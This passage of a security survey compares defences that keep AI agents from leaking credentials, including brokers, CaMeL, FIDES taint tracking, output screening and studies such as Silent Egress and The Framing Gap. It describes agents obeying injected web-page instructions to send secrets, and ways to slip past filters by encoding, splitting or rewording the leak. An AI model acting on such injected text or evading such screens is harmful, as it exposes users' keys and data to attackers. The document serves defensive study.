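DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* points out that a stolen token works for as long as it is valid. An attacker's software can use it within seconds, so a short lifetime mainly protects against later use. Until the token expires, its narrow permissions limit the damage.

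GitHub narrows permissions by splitting the work into jobs. The agent's job has read-only access, and the system stores any changes the agent proposes. After the agent finishes, fixed filters can limit the number of changes and remove secrets and web addresses. A second model then checks for leaked secrets and malicious code. Separate jobs apply whatever passes, each with only the permissions it needs. For example, the job that posts comments can't change code.

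For some models, GitHub also supports workload identity federation instead of a stored API key. The job proves its identity to the model's provider and receives a temporary credential, so there is no permanent key to steal.

### A broker that holds the real key

A credential broker is a program outside the agent's container that holds the real key and adds it to requests as they leave. In an example from ZenML, an agent requests a page from an internal wiki through a proxy, which inserts the access token into the request's header. The agent gets the page without seeing the token. Docker gives its sandbox a placeholder instead of the key, and the real key can stay in a password manager until the proxy needs it.

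With such a broker, `FERRY_API_KEY` would contain a placeholder. The broker would substitute the real key when Nadia's software contacted the booking service, but not when the agent contacted `collector.example`, so the stranger's log would contain the useless placeholder. This works only if the operator ties each key to the hosts that may receive it, because a broker that added the key to every request would also send it to the stranger.

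GitHub uses one proxy for language model keys and a separate gateway for MCP server credentials. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists similar designs at Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain. Infisical sells a broker, but its list suggests that the idea has spread beyond research prototypes.

A broker prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. An injected instruction could still make the agent send a request to cancel bookings, and the broker would add the key that makes the request valid. The broker would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. GitHub warns that its model proxy does not authenticate callers separately, so operators shouldn't rely on it to block requests from other code in the agent's container.

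*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) addresses misuse by approving individual requests. When the agent reads an invoice, a gateway stores the document and gives the agent a reference, such as INV_42, with a short summary. The agent can propose sending INV_42 to an approver, and a policy program checks the complete request, including the recipient. If the program approves the request, it ties the approval to a keyed fingerprint that changes if any field changes. Only a separate program, the executor, can contact the email service. It recomputes the fingerprint before fetching and sending the invoice, and refuses if the fingerprints differ, as they would if a hijacked agent changed the recipient after approval.

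Ma and Schmid tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. On one benchmark, SecureClaw cut the attack success rate from 92% to zero. On another, which counts secrets that appear in final answers, messages between agents or shared memory, it cut leaks from 94% of cases to 3%. Faramesh, a rival defence, also stopped every attack on the first benchmark, but its leak rate on the second was 94%, the same as with no defence. Blocking harmful actions therefore doesn't stop a secret from spreading once the model has read it. SecureClaw's protection depends on the gateway correctly recognising which data is sensitive.

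### Separating the reader from the planner

An operator can also keep strangers' text away from the agent. In public projects, GitHub's gateway by default shows the agent only content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. This restriction would defeat the purpose of an agent that sorts bug reports from the public, and many other tasks need both private data and outside text.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models for such tasks. A planner takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A reader processes outside text but has no tools. The reader's summary of an email, for example, goes into a named slot, and the planner can tell the program to display that slot without receiving its contents.

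Researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design, and Willison (2025) acknowledged it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reader has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

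*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system designed to fix this. Its planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, the program fetches the email, has the reader extract the address and sends the reminder there. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, including that the address came from an email, which an outsider may have written. If the policy allows sending only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops at an unknown address and can ask the user.

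Injected text can't add steps to the program, because the planner wrote the program before anyone opened the email. The text can still corrupt a value, such as the address, so the policies have to catch corrupted values. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must write and maintain these policies, and that users may get so tired of frequent questions that they approve everything.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The revised version of the CaMeL paper reports 77%, against 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL can reduce task completion much more with a weaker model. When Ma and Schmid ran an adapted version with GPT-4o-mini, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks (30%), compared with 70% for the undefended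 agent. Their adaptation may account for some of that drop.

### Taint tracking, step by step

CaMeL's record of where values came from is a form of taint tracking, which labels data by its origin and keeps the label with the data as it moves through a system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it came from a trusted source.

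Suppose Nadia's key may go to the booking service, host A, but not to `collector.example`, host B. In the simplest version of the method, the labels work like this:

1. Nadia's request is trusted and anyone may read it, so the context window starts with that label.
2. The agent reads the key, whose label is "trusted, host A only". The context window now has the same label, because only someone entitled to every part of combined data may read the whole.
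3. The agent opens the forum thread, whose label is "untrusted, anyone". One untrusted part makes the whole context untrusted, but host A is still its only permitted reader.
4. The model writes a tool call that would send data to host B. Nobody can tell exactly which text influenced the model, so the call inherits the label of the whole context, "untrusted, host A only".
5. Before the call runs, a program outside the model checks two rules. A call with real consequences must have a trusted label, and everyone who would receive the data must be a permitted reader. This call breaks both rules, so the program blocks it.

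Costa and colleagues write the combination in step 3 with the symbol ⊔, called a join:

(trusted, {A}) ⊔ (untrusted, everyone) = (untrusted, {A})

The lists of readers are intersected, and "untrusted" overrides "trusted". The outcome therefore depends on what the agent read before it made the call:

| Read before the call | Destination | Trust rule | Reader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Host A | Pass | Pass |
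| Key | Host B | Pass | Fail |
| Key and forum thread | Host A | Fail | Pass |
| Key and forum thread | Host B | Fail | Fail |

If the agent encoded the key or split it in two, the label would stay the same because the check ignores what the text looks like. But the method requires tools whose inputs and outputs the system can label. It would miss a terminal command that reads and sends the key in one step, so a coding agent with an open terminal also needs a clean environment.

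On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded against FIDES, so the rules provide much of the protection. The researchers labelled as untrusted every data field that at least one benchmark attack used. A real operator doesn't know which fields attackers will use, and a field wrongly marked as trusted could let an attack through.

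### What the guarantee leaves out

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that private data can't flow directly into something an outsider sees. This guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices, such as which of several public pages it opens. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this gap and argues that such leaks can be made efficient when data and control are interchangeable.

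Costa and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker guarantee because a stronger one would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call once the agent might have read something private. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks in CaMeL through the number of times a program repeats a request, the errors it produces and the time it takes. Their suggested fixes include limiting repetitions that depend on a secret.

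Later work has extended the split between planner and reader to agents that operate a computer through its screen, which is harder because the planner has no access to the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write instructions in advance for each situation it could foresee. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

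Without protection, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 of the test tasks. With the split, it completed 62 of them (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Attackers could not add steps to a plan, but they could steer the agent into a harmful branch already in the plan. In one test, a fake cookie notice led it to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out the data policies of CaMeL and FIDES because such policies are hard to apply to a tool that only clicks a point on the screen.

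### Agents need credentials to be useful

Supporters argue that an agent can deploy a website, query a database or change a booking without seeing the key, because a broker can use the key for it. This is their reply to the objection that an agent without credentials can't do such tasks. Nothing in Nadia's work depends on which characters the key contains, so her agent can debug just as well when a broker uses the key for it.

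This reply is weaker for other private data, because an agent can't review a contract without reading it. SecureClaw's summaries keep at most eight fields or items from each group and cut text fields to 512 characters, which may be enough to forward an invoice but not to check a long contract for errors. SecureClaw completed 61% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, compared with 70% for the undefended agent. Ma and Schmid don't claim that the user wanted every action their policy allows.

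### Labels spread until most actions are blocked

In the third row of the table above, the agent can't contact the booking service after reading the forum thread, even if Nadia asked it to. Researchers call this problem label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic ways to relax the labels.

FIDES reduces label creep by storing text in a variable that the planner can pass to a tool but not read. It does this only when the text would make the context's label more restrictive. If the planner needs information from the text, a separate model without tools reads it, and the system can limit that model's answer to yes or no. A policy can then accept the answer, since one bit is unlikely to carry a usable injection.

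Costa and colleagues measured the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed with and without the rules. Their experiment used variables and the separate model but did not limit the form of that model's answers.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
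| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules, but it completes 34 points fewer than an agent without rules. Using o1, an early reasoning model, doubled the advantage over the ordinary agent to 16 points because o1 handled the variables better. Newer models may reduce the loss further, but some failures are intended. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted.

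More precise labels could help with the remaining failures. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced the model's answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so that it inherits fewer labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) has a second model compare the outgoing text with every private record that might have influenced it, looking for paraphrases and coded references. This may let more legitimate messages through, but it again relies on a model's judgment, which taint tracking was meant to avoid.

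Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who recommend deliberately limiting agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks. The researchers acknowledge the lost capability but consider the added security worth it. That tradeoff seems reasonable for an agent that processes invoices, but it is harder to accept for a general coding agent, which users value for handling problems they did not foresee.

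### Existing tools expect a key in the environment

Much existing software reads its key from an environment variable and stops if the variable is empty. A placeholder solves this for many tools, since the software finds a value there and the proxy later replaces it with the real key.

Products don't always keep every key away from the agent. NVIDIA says its agent sandbox, OpenShell, protects the keys used for requests to language models. A router outside the sandbox removes any key the agent supplies and adds the real one. For credentials in general, NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026) claims that agent code never receives the real values, but also says that the agent receives credentials as environment variables when the sandbox starts. An operator should therefore check what each variable contains before relying on the claim.

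A placeholder alone doesn't work for some tools. Amazon's cloud software, for example, uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each request, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. The proxy would have to sign the request again with the real key, which requires extra code for that service. Without that code, the operator has to give the tool a real token, preferably one that has few permissions and expires soon.

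## Can a screen recognise a secret that has been altered or split?

As long as some tools need a real key within the agent's reach, searching outgoing messages may be the last chance to stop a leak. The four approaches differ first on whether that search can work. Supporters of screening argue that it can because stolen keys are usually recognisable as keys. Critics reply that an attacker who controls an agent can make it alter the key before sending it, and an agent that can run a script can change a string in countless ways.

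### How a secret loses its recognisable form

An exact-match rule for Nadia's key searches for `FAKE-FERRY-0417`. If the agent encodes the key in Base64, the new string contains the same information but shares no long run of characters with the original, so the rule misses it. A screen that decodes Base64 first would still find the key. But if the agent encrypts the key, only the recipient can recover it.

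Blocking everything unreadable would often block harmless web traffic, which is full of random-looking text. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared scanners on the code that web applications send to browsers. SecretFinder, which relies on regular expressions, raised 1,402 false alarms. Scanners reported harmless strings such as file fingerprints added by build tools. Another scanner, JSluice, returned every value formatted as a UUID, a standard random identifier, even if it only identified a form field.

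A scanner can miss an unaltered key because of the text around it. Mishra found that Gitleaks version 8.21.2 missed six of the nine key types it normally detects when certain punctuation marks followed the key. One of these marks separates the parameters in a web address, so the scanner could miss a key because another parameter came after it. Mishra did not test encodings but expects them to reveal another group of defects.

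Splitting a secret defeats rules that match only the whole secret. Some credentials already come in two parts. In Mishra's tests, TruffleHog never reported an Amazon access key that appeared alone, but always reported one when the matching secret key was in the same file. A screen with that rule could miss both parts if an agent sent them in separate requests.

A screen can also search for pieces of a key. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a monitor that stores a fingerprint of every eight-character stretch of each registered secret and compares these fingerprints with the agent's output. Nadia's 15-character key contains eight such stretches. The monitor can recognise any one of them, but not a piece of seven characters or fewer.

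Shorter stretches create other problems. One four-character stretch of Nadia's key is "FERR", which would match whenever someone at the ferry company writes "FERRY" in capitals. Fingerprints of short stretches are also easy to reverse. An alphabet of 64 characters allows only about 17 million four-character strings, so a thief who stole the list of fingerprints could try them all and recover the pieces of the key.

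Alternatively, the screen can keep a record of what the agent has sent to each host and search the combined text for the secret. This works if the pieces all go to one host, in a recognisable order, before the screen discards its record. An agent that sent one character a day would need about two weeks to send Nadia's key. Cumulative leakage scores are meant to catch slow leaks like this, but Chauhan and Revankar tested theirs on written answers, not web requests.

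Some secrets have no fixed form even before they are altered or split. *AssetHarvester* (2024) describes secrets that protected real assets but had low entropy, which leads scanners to reject them. Contracts and passenger lists have no key format either. In the Claude Cowork theft, the attacker stole a property document, and the only credential in the request was the attacker's own.

Exact matching also needs a list of the hosts allowed to receive each key, because Nadia's software legitimately sends her key to the booking service. It therefore depends on a rule about destinations, although its supporters present screening as an alternative to such rules.

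### The ceilings on entropy

Entropy scores have two ceilings. The one that lets short passwords escape is log₂ n bits for a string of n characters. The other depends on the number of available symbols, since a string written with k symbols cannot exceed log₂ k bits however long it is. Together these give:

H ≤ log₂ min(n, k)

The table applies this to two cutoffs: 3.5 bits, as in Gitleaks, and 4.0, as in an experiment at eBay described below.

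| Text | Highest possible entropy | Can it exceed 3.5? | Can it exceed 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of 4 characters | 2 bits | No | No |
| Piece of 8 characters | 3 bits | No | No |
| Key of 15 characters | 3.91 bits | Yes | No |
| Key of 20 characters | 4.32 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Decimal digits, any length | 3.32 bits | No | No |
| Hexadecimal digits, any length | 4 bits | Yes | No |

Many services issue keys in hexadecimal, which uses only 16 symbols, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. A filter that flags only scores above 4.0 can never catch such a key. A cutoff of 3.5 will still miss some, because a random 32-digit hexadecimal key scores only about 3.6 on average, and some will score below the cutoff by chance. Git's commit IDs are harmless but use the same symbols, so a cutoff low enough to catch the keys will usually catch the IDs too.

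Lowering the cutoff does not help with pieces of a key. To flag a four-character piece, a screen would need a cutoff below 2 bits, because any four different characters score exactly 2 bits. "Oslo", the harmless query in a request for a weather forecast, gets the same score because a capital O and a small o count as different characters. To catch the pieces, the screen would have to either stop almost every word or combine the pieces before measuring them.

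### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent sends a secret in pieces. The researchers, who work at eBay, ran the experiment on their own machines with synthetic data and an agent that used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model.

In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The surrounding program fetched the page automatically and added its title, description and text to the context window, which also held the sensitive data. The page contained instructions to send that data to the attacker's server. The researchers varied three things:

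- where on the page the instructions were: the title, the description, the body or the text of a link
- whether the agent reached the page directly or through a chain of redirects
- whether the instructions asked for the secret whole or in four pieces

This gave 16 combinations, and the researchers ran each one 30 times, for 480 runs. They counted an attack as successful if at least one request reached the attacker's server, which happened in 423 runs (88%). The attack succeeded in 238 of 240 runs when the instructions asked for the whole secret and in 185 of 240 when they asked for pieces. Redirects made almost no difference to the success rate.

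In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer was harmless, so a monitor that reads only the answer would have missed them. But each leak required a tool call, and a screen on tool calls could have examined the address before the request was sent. Lan and colleagues therefore overstate their finding when they describe such leaks as leaving no trace.

The researchers acknowledge that they measured the 88% success rate under conditions that favoured the attacker. They put the secret directly in the context window and gave the model only a minimal system prompt. They suggest that more capable models could be at greater risk because such models follow instructions more reliably. Gray Swan's recent tests do not support this as a general rule, since hidden instructions succeeded against the best models only about 2% of the time within 15 attempts.

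Lan and colleagues then tested each defence in 30 runs. In every run, the agent directly reached a page whose body contained instructions to send the whole secret.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Labels around outside text | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and labels | 17 | 17 |
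| Allowlist of domains | 30 | 0 |
| Rules for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 20 and 17 could easily be chance in a test of this size, but the contrast between the allowlist and the first four rows is much clearer. With the allowlist on, the agent tried to send data in all 30 runs, and the program blocked every attempt. The researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that no reasonable allowlist would include, so the test does not cover theft through an approved site.

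### What the filters' zeros are worth

There were no leaks with the entropy filter, but the filter never blocked anything because the agent never tried to send data. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids high-entropy values when such a filter is active. This is hard to accept because they describe the filter as a check on web addresses and don't mention telling the model about it. Without a defence, the same attack produced a request in all 30 runs. Something else must have changed, and until someone explains it, we can conclude little about entropy filters from this result.

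The filter might not have worked if the agent had tried. It blocked a value only if it had more than 10 characters and an entropy above 4.0. The paper's example of a secret is `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, which has 20 characters. The letter E and the underscore appear three times each, and the other 14 characters appear once:

14 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 + 2 × (3/20) × log₂(20/3) ≈ 3.85 bits

The filter would therefore have let the paper's own example through. Lan and colleagues chose the cutoff because they assumed that typical API keys score between 4.5 and 5.5 bits. A string needs at least 23 different characters to reach 4.5, so no 20-character key or hexadecimal key can reach it.

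The keyword filter has a similar problem. It blocks addresses that contain words such as "secret", "token" or "api_key". The example key contains two of these words, at least if the filter ignores capitals, but real keys rarely contain any. The agent tried to send data in only seven of the 30 runs with this filter. Lan and colleagues say this fits a model that sometimes encodes or reformats the secret. But the filter would have missed an encoded secret, so if the agent had sent one in the other 23 runs, some requests should have reached the attacker, and none did.

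The rules for suspicious addresses blocked all 25 attempts, probably because one rule blocks any path containing "collect" and the attack in the paper sends data to a page called `/collect`. A real attacker could choose any other name, and the rule would also block harmless requests to an online shop that lists its products under `/collections/`.

Nadia's key contains none of the blocked words and scores 3.37 bits, so it would have passed both content filters. Of the defences outside the model, only the allowlist would have been certain to stop her agent's request.

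The figures for split secrets are also unreliable. Lan and colleagues define Leak@k as the share of runs in which any sensitive data, even a fragment, appears in the first k requests. A fragment in the first request should therefore count as much as a whole key. Yet they report that splitting the secret cut Leak@1 from 96.7% to 26.3%, and they present this 73% drop as evidence that splitting hides a leak. In about half of the split runs, a request reached the attacker's server but the first one contained nothing they counted as sensitive. Either the agent sent something else or the researchers' measure failed to detect the fragments.

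For split secrets, the researchers report a Leak@3 of 15.8%, which is lower than Leak@1. This is impossible under their definition, because a run with sensitive data in its first request also has it in its first three. At least one figure must be wrong or follow a different definition. They also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrive, but give no result for it, so the study does not show how often a thief would have obtained a usable key. Their worked example is also incomplete, since its four pieces of four characters cover only 16 of the key's 20 characters.

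Lan and colleagues also did not run any filter against a split secret, although they conclude that splitting bypasses simple data loss prevention. Their conclusion is still right, because a four-character piece has at most 2 bits of entropy per character, and the entropy filter ignored values that short anyway.

The study also does not measure how often the filters raise false alarms, which would have required running them on ordinary requests. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. This confirms that the injected text caused the leaks, but it does not give a false alarm rate for real use, where a company does not know the attacker's server in advance and so cannot detect leaks by looking for requests to it.

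### False alarms among a million requests

A screen that looks for altered or split secrets has to flag more text, and nearly all of that text is harmless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the same problem in network monitoring with a hypothetical small office whose computers write a million log records a day, including ten records from each of two intrusions. If the monitoring software caught every intrusion but wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

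The same arithmetic applies to an agent's requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents make a million requests, ten of which leak a secret, and that a screen catches 90% of leaks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The screen catches nine leaks but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The next table changes only the false positive rate. Its first row uses 2.4%, Betterleaks' rate in its developer's test.

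| False positive rate | False alarms | Real leaks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | About 24,000 | 9 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9 | 47% |

Catching more leaks barely changes the last column, because even a perfect detector would find only one more. Axelsson believed that a security officer faced with such alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. Working through a queue of 1,000 alarms would also take too long. In research cited by Basak and colleagues, attackers began using leaked keys within a minute.

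This problem is often hard to see in tests of agent monitors because so many of the test cases are bad. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluates a detector for failed agent runs on test data in which 87% of runs had failed. At least 97% of the runs it flagged were real failures. The paper calculates that at a false positive rate of 10%, that share would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did.

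Pattern-based rules can do much worse. *StepShield* (2026) tested a pattern-based guard that caught 86% of harmful runs but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. Since about 8% of runs were harmful, 91% of the guard's alarms were false. A language model acting as judge caught 95% of harmful runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones, so 40% of its alarms were false. The paper treats 8% as a realistic share of harmful runs, which seems high for ordinary work. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, more than 98% of the judge's alarms would be false, so false alarms would remain a problem even with a model in place of patterns.

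*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for injected instructions, recommends reporting how many attacks a detector catches at a fixed, low false positive rate. Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases reveals little about the rate of either missed attacks or false alarms. The study also found that input format alone can change the false positive rate, so an operator should measure that rate on its own agents' traffic before relying on a published figure.

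An operator can reduce false alarms by screening only requests that follow the reading of a secret. Suppose these make up one request in 100 and include all ten leaks. The screen in the example would then examine 10,000 requests and raise about ten false alarms and nine real ones. But the system would have to detect every read of a secret, including reads of inherited variables.

A scanner can also test a suspected key with the service that issued it. Basak and colleagues found that this test raised TruffleHog's precision from 6% to 90% and cut its alarms from about 91,000 to 611. The test works only for services that the scanner supports, and TruffleHog does not report a working key if it cannot reach the service. The test also cannot confirm a fragment or an encrypted key, because the service would reject both.

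A false positive rate that would overwhelm a security team can be acceptable if the screen blocks requests automatically, because nobody has to investigate each one. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent that makes 200 requests a day would lose one harmless request every five days, and the agent could often use another source instead.

### What patterns still catch well

Patterns work best on undisguised secrets, and agents often leak secrets in that form. Tapwal and colleagues tested a chain of four agents that passed their work along in a shared context. With no defence, the agents leaked at least one secret in 71.2% of tasks, and the rate was nearly the same whether the request put mild or strong pressure on them to disclose it. The researchers counted a leak only if the final output contained a complete secret, so an exact-match screen with a current list of secrets could have caught every one.

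A screen with such a list would also stop many simple attacks. In the eBay experiment, the first request contained sensitive data in 97% of the runs where the agent was asked for the whole secret. Where the agent copied the key unchanged, an exact match would have found it without an entropy test.

Rules for secrets with distinctive formats also work well. Basak and colleagues found that Gitleaks detected 99% of the different private keys in their test repositories. TruffleHog detected 98% of the database and server addresses that held credentials but only 17% of the passwords. The benchmark's creators had used these two scanners to find the secrets, which favours both. Even so, the gap between addresses and passwords shows how much a recognisable format helps.

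Format rules can scan ordinary text without raising many false alarms. Mishra ran three scanners on 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects. The scanner with the fewest alarms raised ten, or about one per 29,000 lines. All ten were false, and most came from documentation that showed how to write a database address.

These rules belong on outgoing messages, not incoming ones. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested LLM Guard, a set of scanners, on files that contained hostile instructions. Its scanners for secrets and fixed patterns detected none of the attacks. An instruction to steal a key does not need to contain the key, so searching incoming files for keys can miss it.

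Screening may also make an attack less reliable, because the attacker has to give the agent more complicated instructions. In the eBay experiment, the share of runs in which any request reached the attacker fell from 99% to 77% when the attacker asked for the secret in four pieces. Lan and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer instructions and the need to track the pieces across several tool calls. A small model may fail at this more often than a more capable agent such as Devin, which corrected its own errors in Rehberger's test.

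## Does a defence hold when the same attack is reworded?

An attacker can easily reword an injected instruction, and the four approaches differ in how much they depend on its wording. Trained models, classifiers and written policies have to recognise an attack, so they may fail on unfamiliar wording. Allowlists and the split between planner and reader do not depend on the wording. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested both kinds of defence against the same leak presented in different ways.

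### The experiment

A user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The agent's context window also holds a fake session token, and its policy forbids showing the token to the user or sending it to any host except one. The attacker controls only the text of the page. The agent makes one decision, either to finish with a message or to post data to an address. The posting tool only records what the agent gives it, so nothing leaves the machine.

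Each trial uses a clean page and a poisoned one. Rahman and Kim count an attack as successful only if the agent leaks the token with the poisoned page but not with the clean one, which excludes leaks that would have happened anyway. They ran 20 trials per page on their main models and 10 on the others.

The first ten classes of attack were plainly worded and included direct orders, instructions hidden in the page's code and false claims of authority. OpenAI's gpt-4o, a 2024 model, leaked in none of 200 trials. The next set presented the leak as a routine step in the task, or made the attacker's site look like the trusted one. This time gpt-4o leaked in 64 of 160 trials, or 40%. Twenty of the 160 trials used a plain page for comparison and produced no leaks, so the rate for the seven reworded pages was 46%.

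| Model | Plainly worded attacks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Rewording made a large difference on every model except Mistral, though the result for gpt-4o-mini needs some caution. That model leaked in every trial of one plainly worded class of attack, but never on the plain page used as the baseline for the reworded version of that class. The paper does not explain why.

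### How much the wording matters

These averages combine pages whose individual success rates against gpt-4o ranged from 0% to 100%. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of each of the two pages that had always worked. The average success rate fell to 52% for one set and 14% for the other, and individual paraphrases in the first set ranged from 0% to 100%. The averages therefore depend heavily on which wordings the researchers chose.

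An attacker cares more about the best wording than the average one. Rahman and Kim calculate that someone who tried three of the five paraphrases in the first set would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. But this assumes that the attacker starts with a page that works, and such pages were hard to write by hand. When the researchers wrote 13 new pages with different pretexts, none caused a leak in 130 trials, although they had expected some to.

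The policy had little effect on these results. When Rahman and Kim removed it, gpt-4o still ignored the plain attacks, and its leak rate on the reworded ones was 38.1%, compared with 31.9% with the policy in the same experiment. Two identical runs had differed by about as much. They conclude that the model took the injected step as part of its task, and that the attacks did not overcome a refusal.

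Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models, but related studies suggest that wording still matters. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attempts to plant notes in an agent's memory. Across five wordings of the same request, the success rate ranged from 2.5% to 97.5% with GPT-5.4 and from 0% to 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that web agents disclosed private data in less than 13% of cases when a page requested a detail that fitted the task poorly. In three scenarios where the detail fitted better, the rates were between 33% and 79%.

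Disguising a request doesn't always help the attacker, though. In *Hidden in Memory*, explicit requests worked far better than vague ones. *You Told Me to Do It* found that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked the most data when project documentation contained plain commands, while softer suggestions led to more refusals. A defence's result on one wording is therefore a poor guide to its result on another.

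### Detectors and written policies

Rahman and Kim asked gpt-4o-mini only to decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, record, encode or send a secret. It flagged the attack in all 80 checks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. When run as an agent, the same model had leaked the token on most of the attack pages, so it could recognise attacks that it also followed.

Rahman and Kim treat the 100% result as an upper bound because the 80 checks covered only eight different pages and the detector's prompt described the attack it was meant to detect. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, small general-purpose models that were given the user's request caught between 54% and 78% of injections in agents' tool results, at a false positive rate of 1%. Detectors also missed whole classes of attack that their training had not covered. One caught 87% of the injections related to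 the user's task but only 16% of those containing requests for actively harmful code. *You Told Me to Do It* tested six detectors based on language models and found that none was reliable without raising too many false alarms.

A more detailed policy can also help the agent itself. Rahman and Kim told gpt-4o not to sign, encode, record, append or send the token "in any form", and its leak rate on reworded attacks fell from 31.9% to 0% in 120 trials. When they removed "in any form" but kept the list of forbidden actions, the agent leaked in 39 of 80 trials (48.8%). Without that phrase, the longer list was no better than the original short policy. The phrase is quick to add, but its success depends on the model recognising disclosure under every future pretext.

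### Guards, training and separation

The researchers tested several other defences. The "without" column below gives the leak rate for the same attacks on the same model with no defence.

| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard that searches for the exact token | gpt-4o | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Guard that first reverses expected encodings | gpt-4o | 56.7% | 0% |
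| The same guard, against three other encodings | gpt-4o | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Separate channel for outside text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Planner and reader split | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Allowlist | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |

The two guards check outgoing requests. These trials included secrets the attacker had told the agent to alter, unlike the filter tests at eBay. The exact-match guard blocked every unaltered token, which accounts for the whole drop in the leak rate from 56.7% to 50.0%. It blocked none of the re-encoded tokens, which leaked in 60% of trials with or without it.

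The second guard, which decodes text before searching it, stopped every encoding its builders had expected. Of the three they had not expected, one got past the guard in all 20 trials. The other two never produced a leak even without a guard, in one case because gpt-4o could not perform the encoding, so they did not test the guard. The 33.3% leak rate is an average across all three, so it is not a typical rate for unfamiliar encodings.

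### SecAlign

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes SecAlign, a training method that teaches a model to follow trusted instructions and ignore those in outside data. Special markers separate the trusted instructions from the outside data, and a filter removes any copies of the markers from that data. The developers then build preference examples from existing training data and use them to train the model to prefer following the trusted source. This reduced the success rate of both handwritten and computer-optimised attacks to about 0%.

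Rahman and Kim first confirmed that SecAlign worked in their setup. The ordinary Llama model obeyed a standard injection in all 20 trials, and the SecAlign version obeyed it in none. But against the reworded leaks, SecAlign did no better than the undefended model. Rahman and Kim point out that SecAlign's developers trained it for text tasks, and its protection did not carry over to the tool-using agent they tested.

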